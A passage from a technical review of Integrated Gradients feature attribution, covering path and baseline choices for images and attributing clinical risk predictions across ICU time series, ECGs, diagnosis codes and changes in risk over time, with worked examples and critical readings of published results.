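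The method took 1.21 seconds per explanation on average, compared with 1.05 for IG. It satisfies completeness, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance, and it is linear because the path does not depend on the model. Its symmetry guarantee is weaker than IG's, because two interchangeable pixels need not get equal attributions. But if flipping or rotating a picture never changes the model's output, the attributions flip or rotate with the picture.

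Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method still uses IG's fixed baseline. In a small text classification study, the method came close to IG's performance only with a large overlap, so the coarse-to-fine order seems to help mainly with images.

### A reference among predictions

In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) specify the prediction that the path should reach and use an algorithm to find the corresponding input. Their reference is the uniform prediction, which gives each of C classes a probability of 1/C.

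The algorithm first plans a route from the actual prediction p to the uniform prediction q. The square roots of a set of probabilities form a vector of length 1, so every prediction is a point on a sphere, and the shortest route between two of them is an arc. With θ for the angle between √p and √q, the arc is

s(α) = [sin((1 − α)θ) √p + sin(αθ) √q] / sin θ

Squaring the entries of s(α) gives the intermediate prediction. Between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the halfway point is about (0.72, 0.28).

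The algorithm then starts from the photograph and changes the pixels so that the network's prediction follows this route. It limits the size of each step and penalises rough, speckled changes. Without the penalty, the prediction can change a lot while the picture looks almost the same, as in an adversarial attack. FRInGe multiplies each pixel's change by the average of the slopes at the two ends of the step, and adds up the results.

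Martino and Tschiatschek compared it with ten other methods on six ImageNet classifiers. It did best on a score that measures whether the sizes of the attributions, and not only their ranking, match the changes in confidence as pixels are added. It had the highest average on this score for five of the six networks. On ResNet-18, it scored 0.597, compared with 0.577 for Blur IG and 0.443 for IG. Blur IG did better on ordinary insertion and deletion scores, perhaps because those tests also blur the missing pixels.

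FRInGe solves a large system of equations at every step, which makes it 4.7 to 22.3 times slower than IG with 300 steps. One explanation for ResNet-152 took more than five minutes on a fast graphics processor. A simplified version, FRInGe-B, considers only the target class against all others and avoids most of this computation.

Completeness holds only relative to the input that the algorithm reaches, and up to numerical error. On the five networks with a tight limit on step size, the average gap ranged from 1 per cent of the output change on ResNet-18 to 42 per cent on ResNet-50. The final prediction may also be far from uniform. As with Guided IG, the path depends on the model, so linearity generally fails.

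Using a uniform prediction as the reference is itself a choice. In a model of death in hospital, it means a predicted risk of 50 per cent, as with any other undecided baseline. Martino and Tschiatschek accept that other references, such as a tie between two particular classes, may suit other problems.

### Why a baseline is still necessary

Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, write every path as a straight line plus a deviation that is zero at both ends. Completeness fixes the total attribution at F(x) − F(x′), so the deviation can only move attribution between features, as Guided IG did in the example above. The deviation has no effect unless features interact, so it changes nothing if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature. The choice of baseline affects the attributions even in a linear model.

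They also tested how much each choice contributes in practice. Several recent methods keep the path close to real images by using a generative model, which is a network trained to produce realistic data. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024), for example, follows the shortest curves on a surface that such a model has learned. Many of these methods change both the baseline and the path, so a better score doesn't show which change helped.

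Kavak and Wachinger separated the effects of the baseline and the path using three image datasets, two classifiers and two generative models. Replacing the curved paths with straight lines between the same endpoints left the quality of the attributions unchanged or improved it. Each photograph had its own noise image as a baseline, and shuffling these baselines among the photographs improved the deletion score in every setting. Straight lines from plain random noise did as well as the generative methods or better. With equal computing time, averaging over 16 noise baselines did better than averaging over 16 paths from one baseline, and averaging over noise baselines ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures.

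Noise images are about as unrealistic as an input can be, so these results suggest that out-of-distribution points do less harm in image classifiers than many papers assume. They don't show that noise is a good baseline for other kinds of data. The experiments included no medical records, and a doctor would not want to compare a patient with a record filled with random values.

A better path therefore doesn't remove the need to choose a baseline. Blur IG and FRInGe select one by a rule, Guided IG and Spectral IG require the user to supply one, and expected gradients needs a dataset of them. For a risk score, it makes sense to choose the reference patients first and to try a curved path only if the straight line gives implausible results. The curved path's results should then be compared with those from a straight line between the same endpoints.

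## Attributing a prediction to a sequence of measurements

A stay in intensive care fits into a table with one row for each of T time steps and one column for each of D variables, such as heart rate and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Suppose a model makes one prediction from the whole table, for example the risk of death as of hour 48. IG then treats every cell as a feature:

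IG(t, d) = [x(t, d) − x′(t, d)] × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x(t, d) dα

Here x(t, d) is the value of variable d at time t, and x′(t, d) is its baseline value. A table of 48 hours and 32 variables gets 1,536 attributions.

A cell's score is its share of the difference F(x) − F(x′) when all cells move together from their baseline values to their actual values. In a recurrent network, the slope for an early measurement includes its effect through all the later hidden states. Because of completeness, the scores in a column add up to a score for that variable, and the scores in a row add up to a score for that time step.

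The sign of a single cell can be confusing if the model responds to trends. For example, if a model outputs the rise in lactate between two readings, F = x₂ − x₁, then readings of 2 and 5 with a baseline of 1 for both give attributions of −1 and +4. The first attribution is negative, even though the reading was above its baseline, because a higher first reading makes the rise smaller. It doesn't mean that the early lactate was good for the patient.

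A cell's score depends on how often the variable was measured. Suppose a model raises an alarm if any reading is abnormal, so that F = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − x_T), where 1 means abnormal and the baseline is all zeros. A single abnormal reading gets an attribution of 1. If there are ten, each gets 0.1, although any one of them would have raised the alarm. A variable that nurses record every hour can therefore look unimportant when cells are compared one at a time, so comparing column totals is safer.

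Lan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *What Places an Action Boundary?*, describe the same problem in models that find the start and end of actions in videos. Neighbouring moments carry overlapping evidence, so a moment may contribute little when its neighbours are present but a lot when they are absent. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, go further and argue that a single time step is not a meaningful unit, so they score whole regions of a signal, such as one wave of a heartbeat.

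### Why a zero sequence is a poor default

Explanations of time series typically use a baseline of zero in every cell. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, object that the path from this baseline contains only scaled copies of the series, αx. Halfway along the path, a heart rate that climbs from 80 to 120 becomes one that climbs from 40 to 60. IG therefore doesn't measure how the model would respond if the pattern broke, for instance if the second reading had stayed at 80. The scaled-down series may also be unlike anything in the training data.

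The choice of baseline can greatly change the attributions. Suppose a model takes two successive heart rates, x₁ and x₂, and outputs σ(x₂ − x₁), which is 0.5 if the heart rate has not changed and close to 1 if it has clearly risen. For readings of 80 and 120 and a zero baseline, the output rises from 0.5 to almost 1. About 99 per cent of this rise has happened by the time the two heart rates reach 10 and 15, so nearly all of the attribution comes from heart rates too low for any patient to survive. The first reading scores −1 and the second +1.5, which are two and three times the size of the total change. With a baseline of 80 at both times, the first reading scores 0 and the second scores the whole 0.5.

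*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) uses a function whose output depends on one variable only for unrealistic inputs. IG and a temporal version of IG both gave this variable a score of 0.20. The paper counts the score as an error because the variable never affects a prediction on real data. But the function does depend on the variable, so the score is defensible as a description of the function and misleading only as an explanation of its predictions on real data.

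### Missing measurements

In medical tables, zero may also mean that nobody took a measurement. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling EHR timeseries by restricting feature interaction*, rescale each variable so that its median in the training data becomes 0. Their interpolation scheme fills gaps between measurements linearly, carries the last value forward after the final measurement, and enters 0 if the patient never had the test. The model can then distinguish a median result from a missing one only by using the separate indicator (1 for a measurement, 0 for none).

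If the baseline also sets the indicators to zero, part of the attribution goes to the fact that someone ordered the test. For a model with output 0.5m + v, where m is the indicator and v the rescaled result, a result of v = 2 gets an attribution of 2 and the indicator gets 0.5. This may be useful to know, but halfway along the path the indicator is 0.5, a value that no training example has because a test is either done or not.

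If the software fills gaps by copying a lactate of 4 into the next five hours, IG spreads the score of one blood test over six cells, which can look like six abnormal tests. Adding the six scores gives the attribution of the original result, provided that the baseline fills its gaps in the same way. If the software interpolates instead, each filled-in value depends on the tests before and after it, so its score has to be divided between them.

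### A median patient with the same schedule

Zhang and colleagues avoid many of these problems by choosing a baseline patient who had the same measurements at the same times, but whose results were all at the population median. They apply it to networks that predict death in hospital or acute kidney injury from the first 48 hours of a MIMIC-III record, using the 100 most frequently measured variables. Because the median is 0 after rescaling, the calculation is simple:

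IG(t, d) ≈ x(t, d) × (1/50) × Σₖ ∂F(kx/50)/∂x(t, d), with k from 1 to 50

The path still scales the whole table, but in standardised units, where zero is the median. Each value therefore moves from the median to its actual level, and the path doesn't pass through heart rates of 10 beats per minute.

The schedule is the same in the baseline and the input, so the indicators get no attribution, even though the model uses them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the indicators from their network, its AUC for predicting death fell from 0.867 to 0.858. The attributions therefore explain why the patient's results led to a higher or lower predicted risk than typical results from the same tests would have, but not how the choice of tests affected the prediction. The baseline may also represent a rare kind of patient, such as one with twenty normal lactate results, because doctors seldom keep repeating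 a test that gives normal results.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with one patient, whose score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, stayed low while their sodium rose and their blood became more alkaline. They compared a network that lets all variables interact at every time step with one that keeps them separate until the end of the sequence. Both networks' attributions mostly pointed in the direction doctors would expect, but those from the first network jumped even when the measurements hardly changed. Both networks used the same baseline, so the jumps probably come from the network itself. However, the researchers chose to show the four measurements on which the networks differed most.

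### Aligning a baseline with a heartbeat

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. Each beat has a small P wave, a tall and narrow QRS complex with its peak at R, and a broader T wave. In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) point out that no physiological state produces an ECG of zeros. They instead use a recording of the person sitting as the baseline, because cardiologists look for departures from a normal or resting ECG.

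The difficulty is that the two recordings may begin at different points in the heartbeat. If a peak in one coincides with a flat stretch in the other, the factor x − x′ is large there, and the sample can get a large attribution even if the two beats have exactly the same shape. To prevent this, Getnet and colleagues shift the baseline before computing IG. For a target segment y and a resting segment b, they choose the shift p that maximises

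|Σₖ yₖ × b((k + p) mod P)|

P is the length of one resting heartbeat in samples, estimated from the average time between R peaks. The device takes 512 samples per second, so at 60 beats a minute there are 512 shifts to try. Samples shifted off one end of the beat reappear at the other. The sum is largest when the peaks of the two recordings coincide.

A single shift in time can't correct a difference in heart rate. If the heart beats 60 times a minute at rest and 90 times during walking, aligning the first beats leaves the second beats a third of a second apart.

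The researchers tested the method on 54 people who sat, stood, walked, went up and down stairs, skipped and ran. A network recognised the activity from the ECG with 98.5 per cent accuracy. To make the attributions readable, they divided each interval between R peaks into four equal parts and added up the scores in each. The parts around the T and P waves almost always scored highest, while the QRS complex scored low. Getnet and colleagues find this plausible because exertion changes the P and T waves more than the QRS complex. The alignment may also contribute to the result, because the tall R peaks dominate the sum that selects the shift. The method therefore matches the baseline to the input best at the QRS complex, and features that match the baseline get little attribution.

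Scoring larger regions still requires a baseline. Menadjiev and colleagues treat the P wave and the QRS complex as units from the start and score them on the same scale as fixed facts such as age and sex. They find that the replacement for a missing region, such as a flat line or noise, often dominates the explanation.

### Separating when from what

Even with a sensible baseline, IG may identify the right time step but the wrong variable. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested this on 70 synthetic datasets. Most consisted of tables with 50 variables and 50 time steps, in which a known block of cells had slightly higher values for one class and slightly lower values for the other. The team trained recurrent networks, convolutional networks and transformers, kept those with over 95 per cent accuracy, and applied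 IG and other common attribution methods.

The methods usually found the informative time steps but then gave high scores to nearly all the variables in those steps, informative or not. For ordinary LSTM networks, removing the highest-ranked cells lowered accuracy about as much as removing random ones. The type of network mattered more than the attribution method. When the researchers gave the same tables to an image network, which treats time and variables alike, the methods identified the informative cells much better, though the researchers leave the mathematical reason open.

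Their remedy, Temporal Saliency Rescaling (TSR), works with any attribution method and computes the relevance of times and variables separately:

1. Compute the attributions R(x) for the full table.
2. For each time step, set all its variables to zero and compute the attributions again. The time relevance is the sum of the absolute changes in all attributions.
3. For each time step whose relevance exceeds a threshold, do the same with one variable at a time to get the feature relevance.
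4. Multiply the two to get the score of the cell.

For example, if the time relevance of noon is 10 and the feature relevances of lactate and sodium are 4 and 1, their scores at noon are 40 and 10. A variable in an important time step no longer gets a high score unless the variable is also important.

With one type of convolutional network and plain gradients, TSR raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 when the informative block was always in the middle of the table, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when its position varied. A larger area means that the top-ranked cells include more of the informative cells and fewer others. The evidence that TSR improves IG is that the attribution maps looked clearer. TSR did not improve SmoothGrad or Gradient SHAP, two methods that add random noise to the input.

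TSR takes much longer to compute. A table of 50 time steps by 50 variables needs up to 2,550 sets of attributions, or 127,500 gradients if each set is computed by IG with 50 steps. Skipping nine tenths of the time steps in step 3 cuts this to about 300 sets. A faster version masks each variable over the whole sequence and needs only 100 sets, but it gives a variable the same feature relevance at every time step.

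The scores are also products of absolute values, so unlike IG attributions, they don't show whether a measurement raised or lowered the risk, and they don't add up to the change in the output. Masking with zeros brings back the problems of a zero baseline. *WinTSR* (2024) adapts the idea to windows of time and tests it on newer networks, including for regression.

### TIMING

Jang and colleagues keep the sign of IG but change the surroundings in which it evaluates each cell. Their method, TIMING, works as follows:

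1. Choose random segments, each a run of consecutive time steps in one variable, and hold them at their true values.
2. Move all the other cells from zero to their true values and integrate the slopes, as in IG.
3. Repeat with new segments, and average each cell's score over the repetitions in which it moved.

A mask M records which cells move. M(t, d) is 1 if the cell moves and 0 if it stays at its true value. The formula is

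TIMING(t, d) = E[ x(t, d) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αM⊙x + (1 − M)⊙x)/∂x(t, d) dα | M(t, d) = 1 ]

The symbol ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication, and E is the average over random masks in which the cell moves. Because part of the table keeps its true values, the intermediate inputs stay closer to the real input. The method also shows how a measurement affects the output when its relationship to other measurements changes.

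Jang and colleagues draw a new mask at each point of a single path, because integrating a separate path for every mask would take a long time. They can do this because averaging over the masks before integrating gives the same result as averaging afterwards. TIMING therefore needs no more gradients than IG with the same number of steps. A cell that by chance keeps its true value at every point gets no estimate, which is more likely when there are few points and many long segments.

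TIMING satisfies implementation invariance because it depends only on slopes. It also satisfies sensitivity (a) because it reduces to IG when only one cell differs from the baseline. However, it does not satisfy completeness. Suppose F = x₁x₂, the input is (2, 3), and when one feature moves, the other is equally likely to move or stay fixed. A feature gets 3 if both move and 6 if it moves alone. Each feature's average is 4.5, so the scores sum to 9 instead of 6. For the alarm model with two abnormal readings, each reading gets 0.5 if both move and 0 if the other stays abnormal. Each reading's average is 0.25, so the scores sum to 0.5 instead of 1. TIMING therefore gives more weight to measurements that reinforce each other and less to those that repeat each other, and its scores are not percentage points of risk.

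The main ablation compares TIMING with IG and with RandIG, which holds random single cells fixed instead of segments. The test uses a small recurrent network that predicts death from 48 hours of MIMIC-III data. The score, CPD, adds up the changes in the prediction as the 50 highest-ranked cells are removed one by one, so higher is better.

| Method | Removed cells set to average | Removed cells set to zero |
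|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.172 | 0.342 |
| RandIG, half the cells move | 0.175 | 0.353 |
| RandIG, 70% of the cells move | 0.174 | 0.354 |
| TIMING | 0.177 | 0.366 |

The differences are small compared with the standard errors of about 0.011 and 0.021. In the right-hand column, about half of TIMING's gain over IG comes from holding cells fixed at random, without regard to time. A second ablation varied the segments. The score was between 0.345 and 0.358 with a maximum length of 10 hours, and between 0.354 and 0.366 with a maximum of 48 hours. A 48-hour segment covers a variable's entire history, so part of the benefit may come from holding whole variables fixed rather than from preserving short-term patterns.

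Holding segments fixed also creates sudden jumps where a true value meets a shrunken one. Lan and colleagues suspect that such jumps affect their video models' estimates of where an action starts or ends. Their method starts from the average input, restores the time steps in many random orders, and averages the attributions. For start and end times, it restores neighbouring steps together to limit the jumps. A setting controls how much the restoration of one step overlaps with that of the next. If all the steps move together, the result is IG, and as the overlap shrinks to zero, it approaches the Shapley value. Every path runs from the same baseline to the full input, so averaging over the orders preserves completeness, which TIMING lacks. Lan and colleagues report more faithful attributions than existing methods on two video datasets. For start and end times, however, they also mix in scores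 from other baselines, and the combined scores are no longer complete.

### Diagnosis codes

Many records consist mainly of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. Software stores each code as an arbitrary number, and IG can't meaningfully interpolate between such numbers. The documentation of PyHealth, an open-source library for models of health data, gives the example of type 2 diabetes as code 245 and an empty entry as code 0. A quarter of the way along the path from 0 to 245, the code would be 61.25, which doesn't exist. Rounding it to 61 would not help, because code 61 could stand for an unrelated condition, such as a broken wrist.

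The solution is the same as for words in a language model. The network first looks up each code's embedding, a list of numbers that it learned in training, and IG moves these numbers gradually from a baseline embedding to the actual one. Their attributions sum to the score of the code:

score of code j = Σₕ (eⱼₕ − e′ⱼₕ) × average slope for eⱼₕ

Here eⱼₕ is the h-th number in the embedding of code j, and e′ⱼₕ is its baseline value. Because of completeness, the scores of all codes from one visit add up to a score for the visit. The intermediate embeddings still don't correspond to any real code.

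*Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (Du, Adamek and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach with a model trained on data from 75 million patients. The model sorts laboratory results into ten bands by percentile and adds an embedding for the band to the embedding for the test. The baseline is all zeros, and the score covers the test and its result together. A high score for a glucose test could therefore reflect a high result or only that the patient had the test. Because the two embeddings are added, multiplying each one separately by the average slopes would split the score exactly between the test and its result.

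Du and colleagues prefer IG to Shapley-based methods because the number of gradients it needs doesn't grow with the length of the record, although each gradient takes longer to compute for a longer record. Their model takes at most 512 codes from at most five years and drops the earliest events in longer records, so a diagnosis too old to be included can't receive any attribution.

The choice of baseline embedding remains open. PyHealth uses the embedding for an unknown code by default. Amirahmadi, Etminani and Ohlsson (2026), in *Group-Sparse Manifold-Aware Integrated Gradients for Multimodal Transformers on EHR Trajectories*, use the average embedding in their validation data, which keeps the path closer to typical records. They tested it on predictions of new heart failure in MIMIC-IV and of early death in a second dataset, MDC. They measured faithfulness by how much the prediction changes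 when the highest-ranked codes are removed and when only those codes are kept, and the average embedding improved both measures.

They also want explanations that concentrate on fewer codes. Their method keeps the straight path but changes the schedule to α(t) = t^θ, where t runs from 0 to 1. With θ above 1, more of the steps fall near the baseline, and with θ below 1, more fall near the input. For each patient, the method selects the θ that gives the smallest ℓ₂,₁ norm:

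Σⱼ √(Σₕ aⱼₕ²)

In this formula, aⱼₕ is the attribution of the h-th number in the embedding of code j. The square root measures the size of one code's attributions, and the norm adds these sizes over all codes. Penalising the norm tends to push all of a code's attributions towards zero together. The norm was 9 to 18 per cent lower than with ordinary IG from the same average baseline, with a negligible change in the two measures of faithfulness.

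The reduction is hard to interpret. Moving along the same line at a different speed doesn't change the exact IG integral, as long as the calculation accounts for the speed. The lower norm must therefore come from the error of using a limited number of steps, or from weighting the slopes differently from IG, which generally breaks completeness. A lower norm also doesn't necessarily mean the doctor has fewer codes to read, because shrinking every attribution by 10 per cent would lower the norm by 10 per cent too.

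## Explaining why a prediction changed over time

The methods for sequences described so far explain one prediction at a time. But a monitoring model produces a new risk estimate at every step, and Hardt and colleagues argue that doctors often need to know why the estimate rose between two times, t₀ and t₁. Many hospital patients are at high risk throughout their stay, and repeated alerts about that risk can lead staff to ignore alerts. An alert about a recent rise is more useful because there may still be time to treat the cause. However, dozens or hundreds of new results may have arrived since the doctor's last visit, and in a critically ill patient many are abnormal for reasons unrelated to the alert.

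Explaining why a predicted risk rose is different from explaining why it is high. A heart rate that has been fast for two days may account for much of a patient's risk, but not for an increase in the past hour. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-XAI*, give the example of a 50 per cent risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which is good news if the risk was 90 per cent before and bad news if it was 10 per cent. The comparison is between predictions made at two different times, not two points on a single survival curve.

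A simple approach is to compute ordinary attributions for the prediction at t₁ and ignore every input from before t₀. This removes old results, but a new result that only repeats an old one keeps its attribution score. For IG, Hardt and colleagues change the baseline instead.

### The carry-forward baseline

Their method, Temporal Integrated Gradients, compares the patient's actual record with one in which no result has changed since t₀:

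1. Copy all inputs up to t₀ from the actual record into the baseline.
2. Replace each result after t₀ with the last result of the same test at or before t₀.
3. Keep the measurement schedule, so that the baseline has results and gaps at exactly the same times as the actual record.
4. Apply IG to the risk at t₁, moving from the baseline to the actual record.

Hardt and colleagues illustrate the baseline with four temperature readings in degrees Fahrenheit. In their example, a doctor wants to know why the risk rose between 1:30 pm and 3 pm.

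| | Noon | 1 pm | 2 pm | 3 pm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual record | 99 | 100.1 | 100.2 | 100.9 |
| Baseline | 99 | 100.1 | 100.1 | 100.1 |
| Change | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The first two readings get no attribution because they are the same in both sequences. Along the path, the 3 pm reading rises from 100.1 to 100.9 and crosses the fever threshold of 100.4, so its average slope includes any steep rise in risk around that value. The 2 pm reading changes by only 0.1 degrees and stays below the threshold.

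The carry-forward baseline is meant to match the doctor's question, not to be neutral. It contains the patient's history and may already have a high predicted risk. The median-patient baseline of Zhang and colleagues also keeps the measurement schedule, but it can assign part of the risk to a sodium level that has been low for years, whereas the carry-forward baseline assigns it none unless it changes. With the carry-forward baseline, each reading also moves only between two values that the patient actually had.

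The rule has no value to carry forward if the patient first had a test after t₀. Hardt and colleagues mention a patient whose lung volume per breath was a normal 500 ml but still raised the predicted risk, partly because hospitals record this value only for patients on a ventilator. If a patient went onto the ventilator after t₀, there is no earlier reading to use as the baseline. Using the population median instead would give a reading of 500 ml almost no attribution, although the start of ventilation may be the most important recent event.

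As with the median patient, keeping the schedule also means that the attributions leave out the effect of testing itself.

### What the attributions add up to

Hardt and colleagues analyse their method on a simple system with a linear memory and a quadratic risk. A version with one input per step is

hₜ = 0.5hₜ₋₁ + xₜ,  pₜ = 0.5hₜ²

The hidden state h halves at each step before the new input is added. The risk p is a score here, not a probability. Starting from h = 0 with inputs 1, 1 and 2, the system gives:

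| Step | Input | Hidden state | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.75 | 3.781 |

Between steps 2 and 3 the risk rises by 2.656. The carry-forward baseline used to explain this rise repeats the last known input, so its inputs are 1, 1 and 1. Its hidden state at step 3 is 0.75 + 1 = 1.75, and its risk is 1.531. The slope of the risk with respect to the third input equals the hidden state, which goes from 1.75 to 2.75 along the path and averages 2.25. The third input changes by 1, so its attribution is 2.25, and the other two inputs get zero.

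The attribution falls short of the actual rise by 0.406. IG is still complete, but completeness refers to the baseline sequence, which has a risk of 1.531 at step 3, and not to the earlier prediction of 1.125. In general, the rise consists of two parts:

p(t₁) − p(t₀) = [p(t₁) − p_b(t₁)] + [p_b(t₁) − p(t₀)]

Here p_b(t₁) is the risk at t₁ for the baseline sequence. The attributions add up to the first bracket. The second bracket is the change that would have occurred even if every new result had repeated the last one, and it is not attributed to any measurement.

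This leftover change can cause confusion whether it is positive or negative. If the third input had been 1, the risk would still have risen by 0.406, but every attribution would be zero. An alert could then go off with no nonzero attribution to show the doctor. With inputs 4, 1 and 2, the risk rises by 1.625 from step 2 to step 3, but the third input gets an attribution of 3. If the third input had stayed at 1, the risk would have fallen by 1.375, because the effect of the large first input was fading. A display should show the leftover next to the attributions. This takes no extra work, since software already needs the output at the baseline to check completeness.

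Part of the leftover in the first example arises because a third measurement was taken. Without it, the hidden state would have halved to 0.75 and the risk would have dropped to 0.281. An unchanged result still adds to the hidden state, much as a repeated blood test can raise the predicted risk in a model that associates testing with higher risk.

The system also shows why plain gradients can favour certain times. The gradient for an input halves with each later step, so a reading from ten steps ago has about a thousandth of the gradient of the newest one. If the memory factor were greater than 1, the oldest inputs would have the largest gradients. Using networks such as LSTMs or limiting the explanation to recent inputs reduces this problem.

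Hardt and colleagues also tried a method that does account for the whole rise. They feed the network one result at a time and assign each change in risk, pₜ − pₜ₋₁, to the result that arrived at step t. The changes between t₀ and t₁ add up exactly to p(t₁) − p(t₀), and the third input in the example gets all 2.656. But this method also credits a result with any delayed effect of earlier results that appears at the same step. The changes are also noisy, so the researchers add the penalty η Σ(pₜ − pₜ₋₁)², with η = 0.005, to the training objective, which smooths the risk curve.

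The software library Time Interpret also uses the name Temporal Integrated Gradients, but for a different method. For each time step, that method cuts the sequence off at that step and moves only that step's input from the baseline to its actual value. With the library's default baseline of zero, the third input in the example gets an attribution of 3.5 instead of 2.25. Anyone reporting results under this name therefore needs to say which method they used.

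### How clinicians rated the explanations

Hardt and colleagues tested the explanations on more than 50,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, all longer than 24 hours. Their alert system compared a patient's risk of dying in hospital, as predicted every two hours until hour 24, with the risk predicted 12 hours after admission, when a doctor would have finished the morning's rounds. It raised an alert if the risk had grown by at least half, to 20 per cent or more. The researchers randomly selected patients with a first alert and at least 40 new events, because a doctor could read through a shorter list.

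One intensive-care doctor and two medical students jointly rated 40 alerts. They had the patient's chart up to hour 12 and saw, in random order, each method's three highest-ranked new results, all from different tests. They judged how likely each result was to mean that the patient had got worse. A result counted as correct if they chose "very likely" or "extremely likely", and a method's precision is the share of its results that were correct.

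The comparison methods included attention, which uses weights that the network learns for earlier inputs, and two statistics that don't use the network. The odds ratio compares death rates between patients with and without a test value in a given range. The Rothman index divides the risk for that range by the risk at the test's average value. The "change" versions subtracted the highest weight the same test had received up to t₀.

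| Method | Precision of top three, deterioration | 95% interval | Precision of top result, kidney injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Integrated Gradients | 0.57 | 0.47 to 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Odds ratio, recent inputs | 0.52 | 0.42 to 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Rothman index, change | 0.52 | 0.42 to 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Odds ratio, change | 0.52 | 0.39 to 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Smoothed changes in risk | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.47 |
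| Attention, recent inputs | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Gradients, recent inputs | 0.31 | 0.23 to 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Random choice | 0.24 | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.10 |

Temporal Integrated Gradients had the highest precision, but its interval overlaps almost completely with those of the three statistics. There were three results for each of 40 alerts, so a difference of 0.05 is about six results out of 120. Its lead over plain gradients is much larger and more convincing. Smoothed changes, the method that accounts for the entire rise in risk, reached a precision of only 0.40, so accounting for the full rise didn't make its explanations more useful to the raters.

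The last column comes from a check without human raters. The researchers trained the network to detect acute kidney injury, which they defined as a rise in creatinine (a waste product in the blood) or low urine output. An explanation counted as correct if its top result was a recent creatinine or urine value. On 100 cases, the new method beat the best statistic by 0.02, or two cases.

The ratings measure whether the results look like signs of deterioration to a clinician, not whether they caused the alert. Statistics that ignore the network also did well, so a method can get good ratings without measuring what caused the alert. The study couldn't have tested whether the results caused the alerts, because one model raised the alerts and separate models produced the explanations. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may therefore not be faithful to the alerts. They separated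 the models so that the quality of the alerts would not affect the comparison of explanations.

One case shows what the carry-forward baseline can contribute. The predicted risk for a patient with presumed sepsis rose from 62.3 to 86.2 per cent. The odds ratio selected a temperature of 102.8°F, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100 per cent. The temperature and urine output had already been abnormal, and the oxygen level had already been 100 per cent. A high oxygen level probably indicates risk only because it is common in patients on ventilators. A rater accepted the temperature and urine output but not the oxygen level.

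Temporal Integrated Gradients selected low urine output, a diastolic blood pressure of 55 mmHg and a mean blood pressure of 74 mmHg. The two pressures were only somewhat low, but they had previously been normal for hours, at 72 and 95 mmHg. The raters accepted all three results. A carry-forward baseline could not have given any attribution to the unchanged oxygen level, because the baseline value would also have been 100 per cent. A doctor on the team described this single case, so it illustrates the difference between the methods but doesn't show how often that difference matters.

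### From one record to the next

Later work has extended the idea. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (2020) suggests combining Temporal Integrated Gradients with human-named concepts. In *Batch Integrated Gradients* (2023), Duell, Fan and colleagues explain a patient's series of records one transition at a time, using each record as the baseline for the next.

If the model scores each record separately, the output at the baseline is the earlier prediction. The attributions for a transition then add up to the actual change in the prediction. Attributions for successive transitions also add up to the change from the first record to the last.

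The records in between affect how that total is divided. Suppose the model is F = x₁x₂ and a patient's successive records are (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 3). Only x₁ changes in the first transition, so it is attributed the whole rise in F from 1 to 2, and only x₂ changes in the second, so it is attributed the rise from 2 to 6. The totals are 1 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. A straight line from the first record to the last gives 2 and 3, as in the earlier table of baselines.

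The path through the middle record has the advantage that the patient was really in that state, but it makes the explanation depend on when the hospital recorded each result. If the laboratory had reported x₂ before x₁, the totals would have been 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. For a network with a hidden state, the previous record alone isn't enough as a baseline, because the prediction depends on all the earlier records too.

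### Subtracting two explanations

*Delta-XAI* deals with models that read a fixed window, such as the last 48 hours. At each step the newest measurements enter the window and the oldest drop out. To explain the change between times T₁ and T₂, Kim and colleagues define a new function that takes all the data from both windows and returns the difference between the two predictions:

g = f(window ending at T₂) − f(window ending at T₁)

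An attribution method made for a single output can then explain g instead of f. The researchers adapted 14 existing methods this way, four of them with small modifications. They had earlier adapted Shapley values to the same problem in *DeltaSHAP*, a method for monitoring patients.

With a fixed baseline, IG's attributions for the difference between two outputs equal the difference between their attributions, because IG is linear. Software can therefore explain each prediction once, subtract to explain a change, and reuse the explanation of the 10 o'clock prediction for a comparison with any other time. The output at the baseline cancels in the subtraction, so the result adds up exactly to f(T₂) − f(T₁).

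Subtraction doesn't work for methods that lack linearity. Dynamask, for example, learns a mask that marks the important parts of an input. Subtracting two masks scored 0.14 on CPD, the cell-removal score from the TIMING tests (higher is better), while applying Dynamask to g scored 11.72.

For methods that are both linear and complete, the change in the prediction splits into three parts. Let A_T(t) be the sum of the attributions that all measurements from time t receive in the explanation of the prediction at T. Then

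f(T₂) − f(T₁) = Σ A_T₂(t) over new times + Σ [A_T₂(t) − A_T₁(t)] over shared times − Σ A_T₁(t) over dropped times

The first sum is the effect of new measurements and the last is the effect of losing old ones. The middle sum covers measurements in both windows. Their values haven't changed, but their attributions can change because the measurements are now older or because a new result has changed how the model uses them. Kim and colleagues call this the delayed effect.

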